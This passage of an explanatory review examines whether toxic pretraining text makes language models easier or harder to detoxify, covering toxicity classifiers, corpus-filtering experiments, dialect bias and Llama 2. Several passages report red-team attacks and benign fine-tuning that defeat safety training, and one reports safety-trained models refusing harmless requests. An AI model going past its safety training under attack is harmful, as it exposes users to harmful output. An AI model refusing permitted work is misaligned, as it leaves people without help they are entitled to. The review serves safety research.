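# Whether toxic text in pretraining makes language models easier or harder to make safe

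## What toxic text in pretraining is, and what making a model safe means

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, where there are insults, slurs and threats. Developers commonly remove some of that material before training, reasoning that a model trained without abusive text will seldom produce it. Some researchers now question this practice, arguing that a model needs examples of abuse to recognise it, and may need them for later training to suppress it cleanly. Whether toxic text makes a model easier or harder to make safe depends a good deal on what "safe" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different things.

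### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did follow. Nobody has to mark any of the text as good or bad. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over all tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

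This objective rewards a model for imitating its training text, including the abuse. Suppose 3 of every 100 continuations of some opening in the corpus are insults. A model that gives insults a probability q after that opening has an average loss of −0.03 log q − 0.97 log(1 − q). This loss is smallest at q = 0.03, so predicting too few insults raises it, as does predicting too many. A model that imitated web text perfectly would produce insults as often as they appear in that text.

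Developers call the result of this stage a base model, and few want to release one as it stands. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why with the example of a common misconception. A model should be able to recognise a misconception that half the population holds, but it should not assert it in half its answers on the subject. In post-training, a later and much smaller stage, developers select the behaviour they want from everything the base model can produce.

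The experiments repeatedly use two methods, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on curated examples of good answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it now imitates these examples instead of the web at large. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a human judge preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for drifting far from the model's starting point.

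Post-training can damage a model's general ability. The usual measure of this damage is cross-entropy loss on ordinary text, which rises if the detoxified model has become worse at predicting harmless web pages. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports a loss of 2.37 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 2.62 for one with 417 million, both on the same web text. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 9.3% and 7.3% for the correct token. A rise of 0.25 is therefore about what would result from shrinking the larger model to a third of its size.

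Loss per token is a coarse measure, though. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's outputs always accepts at least a fraction ε of them, it can raise the loss per token by at most −(1/n) log ε on a text of n tokens. For ε = 0.5 and 100 tokens, that is a barely noticeable 0.007, even though the filter could be discarding every text that mentions an actress.

### What counts as toxic text

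Most of the studies define toxic text by its score from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) set the threshold for toxic text at 0.5, and much later work kept it there. The score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is, so a text at 0.7 need not be any nastier than one at 0.5, as Welbl and colleagues point out. When three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers rated samples by hand, they agreed with Perspective on 88% of web documents but on only 80% of passages written by a language model, which is the kind of text most of these experiments use it to score.

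Perspective also has more serious known failures. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Perspective scores words without their context, so it tends to flag reclaimed slurs and African-American English and to miss hatred in polite language. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while its English equivalent scored 0.97. The service read only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation omits. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without notice, and when other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* collection with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Researchers also disagree about whether the score can be read as a probability. Gehman and Welbl treat it as calibrated, but Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised it on a half-toxic set of texts,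 unlike any real corpus. When the same tool both filters the training data and grades the resulting model, its errors go undetected in both steps. The service is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day, and the company stopped taking new usage requests after February.

Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in the training data for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. That is about 340,000 of roughly 8 million documents, even though OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. In an open replica of the corpus, the share was 2.1%. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, split a much larger corpus of 339 billion tokens into 2,000-token samples and found that 4.14% scored 0.5 or more, which is roughly 14 billion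 tokens of toxic text. Nearly three quarters of the samples scored below 0.2. The toxic share ranged from 0.1% in a set of medical grant abstracts to 18% in a collection of books. If the 501-character limit already applied when these teams did their scoring, the percentages mainly describe the beginnings of documents.

The toxicity of a model's output roughly follows that of its training data, as the arithmetic of the loss predicts, but calling the relationship proportional would be too strong. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on C4, a web corpus that is only 0.6% toxic and whose makers had removed pages containing words on a blocklist. When the model wrote without a prompt, the probability that a batch of 25 short passages included at least one toxic one was 0.16, against 0.33 for GPT-2. These figures imply that about 0.7% of the model's passages were toxic, against 1.6% of GPT-2's.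 GPT-2's training data was about seven times as toxic as C4, but its output was only a bit more than twice as toxic, and the two models also differ in size and design.

### The two test sets

*RealToxicityPrompts* is also the name of the paper's set of prompts, which has become the standard test of what a model tends to write. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half to make a prompt from the first half. An invented example of a harmless prompt is "By nine o'clock the station was full of". The tested model completes each prompt 25 times, usually with no more than 20 tokens, and Perspective scores the completions. Two figures summarise the results. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 completions, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts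 with at least one completion scoring 0.5 or higher.

Both figures describe a model's worst outputs, and they can look alarming. GPT-2 produced something toxic at least once for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. The prompt matters as much as the training data. A model set to imitate Wikipedia wrote the least toxic text when given no prompt, but it still produced something toxic at least once for 44% of the harmless prompts from the web.

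*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) covers hateful text that a word list cannot catch. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, written by OpenAI's GPT-3. Half were meant to be hateful and half benign, and 98.2% contain no slur or swearword. The hateful ones are often grammatical and calm. An automated classifier mistook one of the benign statements, "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong", for hate.

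Researchers use ToxiGen to test two different things. Asking a model to label a statement as toxic or not tests recognition, while giving it the statement as a prompt and scoring what it writes next tests behaviour. The labels are noisy, because for most statements they record what the prompt to GPT-3 was meant to elicit. In a check on 125 prompts, human readers found only 67.7% of the supposedly toxic statements toxic, and only 40.3% when GPT-3 had been steered to fool a classifier. Studies that use the smaller human-rated portion have more reliable labels.

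### Four meanings of "safe"

In the simplest sense, a base model is safe if it rarely produces toxic text, with or without provocation. The completion test measures this directly. This kind of safety mattered most when people used base models without further training, and it still matters for openly released base models.

Recognising toxic text is different from tending to produce it. A model that can tell a veiled insult from an innocent remark can moderate a forum or screen its own drafts. Researchers measure recognition by classification accuracy, or by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. A base model may recognise abuse very well and also produce plenty of it, since it learns both abilities from the same text.

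Detoxification is also judged by how much post-training reduces toxic output and how much general ability the model loses in the process. Toxicity scores measure the first and cross-entropy loss measures the second. Either measurement is nearly useless alone, since a model that never responds, for example, would produce no toxic text.

The last meaning is durability, which is whether a model that behaves well after post-training still does so when it is attacked or trained further. One test is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 200 such prompts, so 50 harmful answers would give a rate of 25%. This rate doesn't quite measure toxicity, because a harmful answer can be polite. The other test is *benign fine-tuning*, which involves no attacker, only further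 training on harmless data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that even ordinary collections of instructions and answers could weaken the safety of finished chat models.

One model can do better than another on one of these and worse on a different one. In the invented numbers below, model A was trained on filtered text and model B on unfiltered text. Each cell gives the number of toxic completions per 100, then the loss on ordinary text.

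| Stage | Model A (filtered) | Model B (unfiltered) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 toxic, loss 2.40 | 10 toxic, loss 2.40 |
| After light post-training | 3 toxic, loss 2.45 | 2 toxic, loss 2.45 |
| After heavy post-training | 1 toxic, loss 2.75 | 1 toxic, loss 2.50 |

A is less than half as toxic as B, so it is the better choice for a developer who plans to release a base model. A developer who needs to get toxicity down to 1 in 100 should prefer B, because reaching that target adds only 0.10 to B's loss, compared with 0.35 to A's. On the scale above, an increase of 0.35 is more than the effect of shrinking a model to a third of its size. This comparison works because both models are held to the same target. If an experimenter gave both models nominally the same treatment and reported only toxicity, the model that had lost more of its ability could easily look better. The table also doesn't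 measure durability, and B might become toxic again after a week of fine-tuning on harmless text such as recipes.

### Two opposed hypotheses

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining. They point out that attackers keep finding prompts that defeat post-training, and that attempts to make models unlearn things have worked poorly. In their words, "alignment is *not* unlearning". They propose changing the pretraining data itself, partly by filtering it and partly by rewriting harmful passages to include an explanation of the harm.

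Li and colleagues start from almost the same observation but draw the opposite conclusion. They cite evidence that post-training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text without removing them. If the model will keep its knowledge of toxicity anyway, they suggest, developers might as well strengthen it, so that the model forms a distinct internal representation of toxicity that later methods can find and suppress. If the model sees too few toxic examples, this representation may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and suppressing toxicity would then damage those concepts too. Li and colleagues expect more toxic text to help only up to some threshold.

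The two groups disagree most about what happens as the share of toxic text rises from zero. If Li and colleagues are right, toxicity after post-training should first fall and then rise again. The position of Maini and colleagues suggests that it would get steadily worse, because each addition leaves more for an attacker or a careless fine-tuner to bring back. The two hypotheses do not directly contradict each other, though. Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with how easily a model can be detoxified, and Maini and colleagues with how well the detoxification lasts, and a model could be easy to detoxify and just as easy to make toxic again. They also study different kinds of data. Li and colleagues use posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, while Maini and colleagues also count fraud, malware and violations of privacy as unsafe, and a model's familiarity with insults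 may have little in common with its ability to write a virus.

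## What happens when toxic web pages are filtered out

To measure directly what toxic text does to a model, researchers have to train the same model several times, changing only how much of that text the corpus contains. Few groups can afford this, because each comparison requires a full pretraining run. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, about half of them to test filters. Their results are the main evidence that toxicity filtering makes a model both less toxic and worse at recognising toxicity. The reduction in toxicity is large, and other work confirms it. The decline in recognition is probably real but much smaller, and the most striking result supporting it may be due to chance.

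### The filtering experiment

Longpre and colleagues used two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. Their copy of C4 included the pages that its blocklist had originally kept out. The Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, court opinions, medical papers and program code. They scored the documents for toxicity with Perspective and made five filtered versions of each corpus by deleting documents that scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. They made another version by deleting every document containing a word on C4's blocklist. For C4, they also built an inverse filter, which deletes the *least* toxic pages, those scoring below 0.06. They then pretrained a new model on each version.

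The researchers measured toxic generation by having each model complete the *RealToxicityPrompts* openings and a second set of template sentences about gender, race and religion, then counting the completions that Perspective rated toxic. They measured detection by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples and testing it on examples it had not seen. The labels came from ToxiGen, Social Bias Frames (a collection of offensive remarks and the stereotypes they imply) and DynaHate (hate speech that people wrote in successive rounds to fool a classifier). The detection score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage chance that the model rates a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

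The table gives the results for C4. Recalculating the generation and detection columns from the individual scores shows that they are average percentage changes from the unfiltered model, not changes in points. The last two columns are raw detection scores on two of the tests.

| Pages removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic generation | Detection | DynaHate, round 4 | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
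| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | 85.7 | 91.4 |
| None | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0 | −0.7 | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | 83.9 | 90.6 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | 82.8 | 90.5 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | 81.9 | 90.5 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | 75.6 | 90.2 |
| With a blocklisted word | 78.6% | −25.6 | −1.8 | 81.8 | 90.7 |

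The strictest filter cut the share of toxic completions on the template sentences from 3.9% to 1.2%, and the share of harmless prompts that drew at least one toxic completion in 25 tries from 41.8% to 19.8%. The blocklist deleted more text than Perspective's 0.7 threshold but reduced toxic output by about the same amount. On the Pile, the pattern was similar but weaker, and the 0.3 threshold reduced toxic generation by 31.1% and toxicity detection by 2.7%.

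A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the text here, although only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more in the earlier measurement. Most of the gap probably comes from the blocklisted pages, which make up 21.4% of this version and were missing from the one that Welbl and colleagues measured. But even if every blocklisted page scored above 0.5, at least 3.6% of the rest would have to as well, which is six times the earlier figure. The two teams must have scored or counted text differently, so their thresholds are not directly comparable.

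Welbl and colleagues had already tried much lower thresholds on C4, with a model of about the same size. They deleted pages with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus. The share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic completion fell from 44% to 28%, 20% and 17%, respectively. Because the team had used Perspective both to filter the pages and to score the completions, they also asked people to rate completions, and the human toxicity ratings fell too. This is good evidence that filtering reduces real toxicity, not just Perspective scores.

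Screening the model's output reduced toxicity more than filtering the corpus did, and it required no retraining. The researchers let the standard model write up to four completions for each prompt and used a separate classifier to select the first one that passed, or the least toxic if none did. With this screen, 5% of harmless prompts drew a toxic completion, compared with 17% for the strictest corpus filter. Using both measures together lowered the figure to 1%.

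### Where the detection loss comes from

The strictest filter lowered the model's toxicity detection score by 5.2%, and about 86% of that loss comes from DynaHate. The score fell from 89.0 to 82.1 on DynaHate's third round and from 84.2 to 75.6 on its fourth, compared with 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen and 91.2 to 89.4 on Social Bias Frames. DynaHate also counts twice in the composite score because Longpre and colleagues entered its two rounds as separate tests. Without DynaHate, the loss would be 1.5%.

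A fall from 84.2 to 75.6 is serious if it is real, because the model would rank 24 pairs in 100 the wrong way round instead of 16. But Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned separately for each dataset, so both DynaHate scores apparently come from one fine-tuned model, and a bad fine-tuning run would lower both. There are two reasons to suspect a bad run. At the 0.5 threshold the round 4 score was still 81.9, so most of the fall happened in one step. And on the Pile, where the 0.3 threshold deleted almost the same share of text, the score fell only from 84.1 to 81.3.

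The strictest filter may also remove text that models need for DynaHate but not for ToxiGen. Perspective tends to miss calmly worded hate like ToxiGen's, so the filter may leave similar text in the corpus. Or fine-tuning alone may be enough to learn ToxiGen, because its statements all came from one language model and may be phrased similarly. Nobody has tested either explanation on these models.

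The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, but all twelve models trained without the more toxic pages have lower composite detection scores than their unfiltered counterparts, and on both corpora the drop grows with each stricter threshold. Chance would rarely produce such a consistent pattern. Individual scores are less reliable. The paper reports two sets of results for unfiltered C4, which differ by 1.9 points on Social Bias Frames and 1.6 on DynaHate's third round, as much as most filters changed the scores. These differences nearly cancel in the composite, which differs by only 0.2% between the two sets.

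Against the second baseline, the inverse filter's average gain is still about 1.5%, because its advantage on Social Bias Frames nearly disappears while its advantage on DynaHate grows. Longpre and colleagues recommend such filters to anyone who wants a model for detecting toxicity, but the filter also makes the model's own output 15.6% more toxic. That increase is less certain than it appears, since the toxic share on the template sentences rose from 3.9% to 4.8%, with margins of error of 0.7 and 0.8 points.

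### What the detection tests measure

All these scores come from models fine-tuned to classify toxicity, each of which went through 10,000 batches of 128 labelled examples. The scores therefore measure how good a toxicity classifier one can build from each model, not how well the base model would recognise toxicity without fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues chose fine-tuning because it suits models of this size. They expect similar differences between models that receive only instructions or a few examples, but they did not check.

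Fine-tuning probably makes filtering look less harmful than it is, because it supplies the kind of example that the filter removed. A model that missed those examples in pretraining can then partly catch up. A gap remained even after 1.28 million labelled examples (counting repeats), which suggests that catching up has limits.

Welbl and colleagues came closer to measuring what the pretrained model itself had learned. Without changing the model's parameters, they trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to predict whether a comment was toxic. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.78 for the standard model and 0.73 for the model trained only on pages scoring below 0.05. (F1 combines the share of toxic comments the classifier catches with the share of flagged comments that are actually toxic, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers call the drop modest, which seems fair given that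 filtering removed 78% of the corpus. A model can evidently learn a good deal about what abuse looks like from very clean text, or from the abuse that Perspective missed.

### Missing toxicity or missing text

A strict filter removes so much text that the model might get worse at everything, including detecting toxicity, just because it has less to learn from. The question-answering results are consistent with this. Longpre and colleagues trained their models to answer questions and tested them on 27 datasets from several fields. With the 0.3 threshold on C4, performance fell by 2.7 on average. It fell most on questions drawn from the web (4.4) and from Wikipedia (3.8), and barely fell on academic questions (0.3). These questions have nothing to do with insults, and the researchers concede that the smaller corpus may have caused the losses.

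The paper lists a single training length for all models of this size, about 185 billion tokens (88,064 steps of 4,096 passages with 512 tokens each). If every run followed it, the models trained on filtered text processed as many tokens as the others, but from a smaller set of text that repeated sooner.

Even so, the amount of text removed cannot fully explain the detection loss, because which text is removed also matters. A different filter, which deletes low-quality pages, kept only 45.6% of C4 at its strictest setting, and detection improved by 1.8%. When Longpre and colleagues removed whole sources from the Pile, taking out program code (19% of the text) raised detection by 0.2%, and taking out medical papers (15%) lowered it by the same amount. Taking out books, which made up less than 7% of the text, lowered it by 1.3%.

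But the pages that a toxicity filter removes differ from the rest in length and quality as well as toxicity. The highly toxic documents in C4 were 2.5 times as long as the average, and the quality classifier rated them above the less toxic ones. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile, but they also contained some of its best-edited prose. A filter for abuse therefore also deletes a lot of fiction and other long, well-written text. Removing the books from the Pile lowered question answering by 2.7, the same as the strictest toxicity filter did on C4. The loss from toxicity filtering is more likely due to removing novels that contain swearing than to removing insults.

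The inverse filter, which removed the 7.8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, also fits this reading. It raised question-answering performance by 1.7 on average, with gains of 4.9 on academic questions and 4.1 on common-sense ones, but a loss of 1.4 on web questions. Pages that score below 0.06 may include many bland ones that teach a model little, in which case deleting them would help whether or not the remaining text was toxic.

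Welbl and colleagues give the best indication of how general the damage is. Their strictest filter raised the model's loss by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic. So the model got worse at ordinary text, though by somewhat less than if it had been shrunk to a third of its size, and much worse at the kind of text the filter had removed. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage from a novel, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the 41.9% scored by a standard model less than a third as large. Again, performance seems to drop most on text from books.

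Longpre and colleagues did not train a model on a random 60.8% of C4, which would have been the cleanest check. If that model's detection score had held steady while the toxicity-filtered model's fell, the missing toxic pages would explain the drop.

### Why quality filters made models more toxic

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering pages for quality made models generate more toxic text, even though insults seem like low-quality text. They used the classifier that Google had built for its PaLM and GLaM models, which favours pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Toxic generation rose by between 7.3% and 11.1% at the four thresholds they tried. Toxicity detection was flat at the mildest setting and improved at the other three. The 1.8% gain at the strictest setting was larger than the gain from the inverse toxicity filter. The caption above these figures in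 the paper's appendix states that quality filtering *decreases* the ability to identify toxicity, but this is evidently a mistake, because the figures and the main text both show an increase.

Part of the rise in toxic output comes from the choice of baseline. The paper compares against its second set of unfiltered C4 results, in which 3.4% of template completions were toxic, rather than the first, in which 3.9% were. Measured against the first set, the increases are all still positive but shrink to between about 3% and 6%.

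Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out*, offer data that might explain the rest. They built two quality filters of a similar type and applied them to samples of the web. The one modelled on popular web pages removed 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that toxicity filters had flagged, so the share of toxic sentences rose by a factor of about 1.26. The filter modelled on Wikipedia had a similar but weaker effect. If Google's classifier behaves similarly, the text it selects has a higher concentration of toxic material, and a model trained on that text would probably produce more toxic text and recognise it better.

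Another result doesn't fit this explanation, however. Longpre and colleagues also trained a model on C4 without its *highest*-quality pages, and the model's toxic output rose by 9.7%. If removing low-quality pages concentrates the toxic text, removing high-quality ones should dilute it. Either quality matters in some way that a single score doesn't capture, as the researchers suspect, or differences of this size between single runs don't mean much. The strict toxicity filter had a much larger effect, halving toxic output.

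### Text by and about minorities

Toxicity filters also remove a lot of text that isn't toxic, and they do so unevenly across dialects. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used a statistical dialect model trained on 60 million tweets to examine what C4's blocklist had removed. It had removed 42% of the documents in African-American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The finished corpus was 97.8% White-aligned English and 0.07% African-American English. A dialect model trained on tweets will misclassify some web pages, but only very large errors could produce a sevenfold difference.

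Most of the pages the list deleted were not the kind it was meant to remove. In a sample of 100,000, only 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a manual check of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

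How unequally filtering affects different groups depends heavily on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how often different filters removed sentences that name a known person. The blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% in all four groups, which is practically no gap. This result is only partly reassuring, because a threshold of 0.8 is very mild, people with a Wikidata entry are not typical, and counting their names doesn't measure effects on dialect.

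Welbl and colleagues measured how filtering the corpus affected the model, removing text with toxicity scores above thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2. Jigsaw advises moderators to act only on scores of about 0.7 to 0.9, and the researchers note that its efforts to reduce bias concentrate on that upper range. Their standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about actresses. Of the ethnic groups they compared, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss in the standard model, at 3.46, and its loss rose most after filtering. The standard model already had a much higher loss on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened that gap.

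Filtering also makes toxicity harder to measure. Once a model is fairly clean, human raters judge most of the outputs that Perspective still flags to be false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the flagged passages from the standard model and 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. A developer who kept filtering until the score reached zero would end up stopping the model from mentioning gay people and would record this as a reduction in toxicity.

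The same bias appears when developers detoxify a finished model. Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to a medium-sized GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). One method trained the model further on harmless comments, and the other three used a toxicity classifier or a second model to steer or screen the output. To compare dialects fairly, they used harmless tweets in African-American English and versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

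One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on the White-aligned versions. At the strongest setting of a second, adjustable method, it was almost 400 times as high. Human judges also found that every detoxified model tended to go off topic when given the first half of a tweet in African-American English.

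Xu and colleagues trace all this to the labelled data. Annotators who don't know the dialect mark it as rude, and comments that mention minorities are often attacks on them, so classifiers learn to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of toxicity. Some of the general rise in perplexity is probably because the methods were trained on online comments but tested on tweets. That difference would affect both dialects, so it can't easily explain the gap between them.

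If the labels are at fault, the harm to minorities is a reason to build better classifiers, not to keep abuse in the corpus. Welbl and colleagues hope that less biased classifiers will reduce this harm. Until they exist, a developer who filters strictly will lose harmless text by or about minorities along with the abuse.

### Larger models and later training

Models of 1.5 billion parameters are small, and a larger one trained on far more text might learn to recognise abuse from the little that a filter misses. Published accounts of larger models don't easily settle this, because their developers usually change several things at once. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) reports that an early version of Teuken-7B, a European model with seven billion parameters, was still too toxic after basic filtering. The developers added a filter for adult content for the last two trillion tokens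 of training data, then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. They credit the combination with a significant fall in toxicity. There was no otherwise identical model trained without the added filter, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from it.

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering C4 at a toxicity threshold of 0.5 reduced toxic output by 35% and the ability to detect toxicity by 1.8%. These figures seem to favor moderate filtering for a developer who plans to release a base model. However, they argue that developers should prioritize detection over reducing toxic output during pretraining, because instruction tuning and output steering can suppress toxic generation afterwards.

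That advice depends on later training working as well, and lasting as long, on a model that has seen the toxic text as on one that has not. They did not test this. They fine-tuned their models to detect toxicity and answer questions, but measured toxic generation only in the base models. Two years later, Li and colleagues started from the losses in detection and question answering. They added 4chan posts to a corpus and compared the models after detoxifying them.

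## Llama 2: leaving toxic text in and relying on safety training

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2 as base models and safety-trained chat models. Meta had left toxic text in the pretraining corpus and relied on the later safety training to suppress toxic output, much as Longpre and colleagues recommend. On a standard test the chat models almost never produced toxic text. But Meta published no comparison with models trained on filtered text, and research on other models suggests that this kind of training suppresses toxicity without removing it.

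### Meta's reasons

Meta's report on the models, *Llama 2* (2023), gives three reasons for not filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data. Unfiltered text makes the models useful for more tasks, such as classifying hate speech. It avoids accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data, which excessive filtering can do. It also lets the chat models learn safe behaviour from fewer examples. Meta therefore says that nobody should deploy the base models without substantial safety tuning.

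The report is a little vague about how much filtering Meta did. It says in one passage that Meta did no "additional" filtering, and in another that Meta refrained from filtering "aggressively". *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus and reviews what other developers have disclosed, takes this to mean that Meta did not filter for toxicity at all.

By Meta's measure, the corpus was not very toxic. Meta scored a 10% sample of the English documents with a classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen, and about 0.2% scored 0.5 or more. If those documents are of average length, that is still more than three billion tokens of toxic text in a corpus of two trillion. But Meta scored each line separately and averaged the results, so a long document with a few vicious lines would count as clean. The 0.2% is therefore weak evidence of whether Llama 2's corpus was cleaner than those other teams scored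 with Perspective.

The evidence for the first two reasons is indirect. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering makes models somewhat worse at detecting toxicity. *Optimus* (2025) uses Llama 2's chat models as toxicity classifiers by treating a refusal as a sign that a text is toxic. This is close to the use Meta had in mind, but refusals depend on safety training as well as pretraining, and there is no filtered Llama 2 for comparison.

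Meta's concern that filtering could erase some demographic groups is reasonable, since other filters have removed a lot of harmless text by and about minorities. Meta counted how often its corpus mentions various groups, but did not filter a copy to see how the counts would change. Safety training can also make the finished model serve some groups badly, which limits how much they benefit from keeping text about them in the corpus. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) tested Llama 2 on harmless prompts and found that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness was sharper for some demographic groups than for others.

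The claim about fewer examples matters most here because it would mean that toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to make safe. Meta presents it as an observation, but the report's safety section never describes the filtered models in that comparison or gives the number of examples that either kind needed. The section cites Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, among others, but those two papers study the side effects of detoxification, and neither varied the number of safety examples.

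Meta tested how the amount of safety data affects Llama 2. It trained six versions on the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, plus between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. It then scored their answers with reward models, which are trained to predict human judgements of safety and helpfulness. Safety improved as the number of safety examples rose, and average helpfulness stayed about the same. All six versions started from unfiltered pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether a filtered model would have needed more safety data. 	Repeating it with a filtered model could have settled that question.

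The other hint is Meta's report that, after a few thousand demonstrations, the model was already writing safe answers that were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Meta then switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The model learned quickly from the demonstrations, but an equally capable model trained on a cleaner corpus might have learned just as quickly.

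### Toxicity before and after safety training

Meta gave its models prompts from ToxiGen and measured the percentage of toxic completions. The table compares the base models of Llama 1 and Llama 2 with Llama 2's chat models. Where model sizes differ slightly between the two generations, Llama 1's size is listed first.

| Parameters (billions) | Llama 1, base | Llama 2, base | Llama 2, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
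| 7 | 23.00 | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| 13 | 23.08 | 26.10 | 0.00 |
| 33 / 34 | 22.57 | 21.19 | 0.02 |
| 65 / 70 | 21.77 | 24.60 | 0.01 |

Llama 2's base models were no less toxic than most of their competitors, and Meta suspects that the lack of filtering may be the reason. These figures can't confirm that, because the four Llama 2 models differ from one another by up to five points, more than most of the gaps between Llama 2 and the others, with no steady trend by size.

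The seven-billion-parameter Falcon model started out less toxic than the smallest Llama 2, producing toxic text 14.53% of the time compared with 21.25%. After instruction tuning, Falcon still did so 7.89% of the time, while Llama 2's rate after safety training was zero. At least in this comparison, what developers did after pretraining mattered far more than how toxic the base model was.

However, ToxiGen prompts are not designed to break a model's safety training. When Meta tried about 2,000 adversarial prompts, human raters judged roughly 4% of the 34-billion-parameter chat model's answers to be violations. Testers attacking the 7-billion-parameter model initially found 1.8 successful prompts per hour of work, which several rounds of further training reduced to 0.45. Many of these violations involved crime or bad medical advice rather than insults, but they show that a model scoring near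 zero on ToxiGen can still produce harmful text.

More safety data also made the models refuse more harmless requests. These refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on a set of 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

### How DPO suppresses toxic output

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to detoxify GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. They compared its parameters and internal activity before and after to find out what happened to its toxicity. The results may not carry over exactly to Llama 2, which is far larger and which Meta trained with RLHF rather than DPO.

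GPT-2 medium represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, which each layer updates in turn. Much of the updating happens in a part of the layer called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which has 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. If x is the current list of numbers, the whole MLP adds

Σ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

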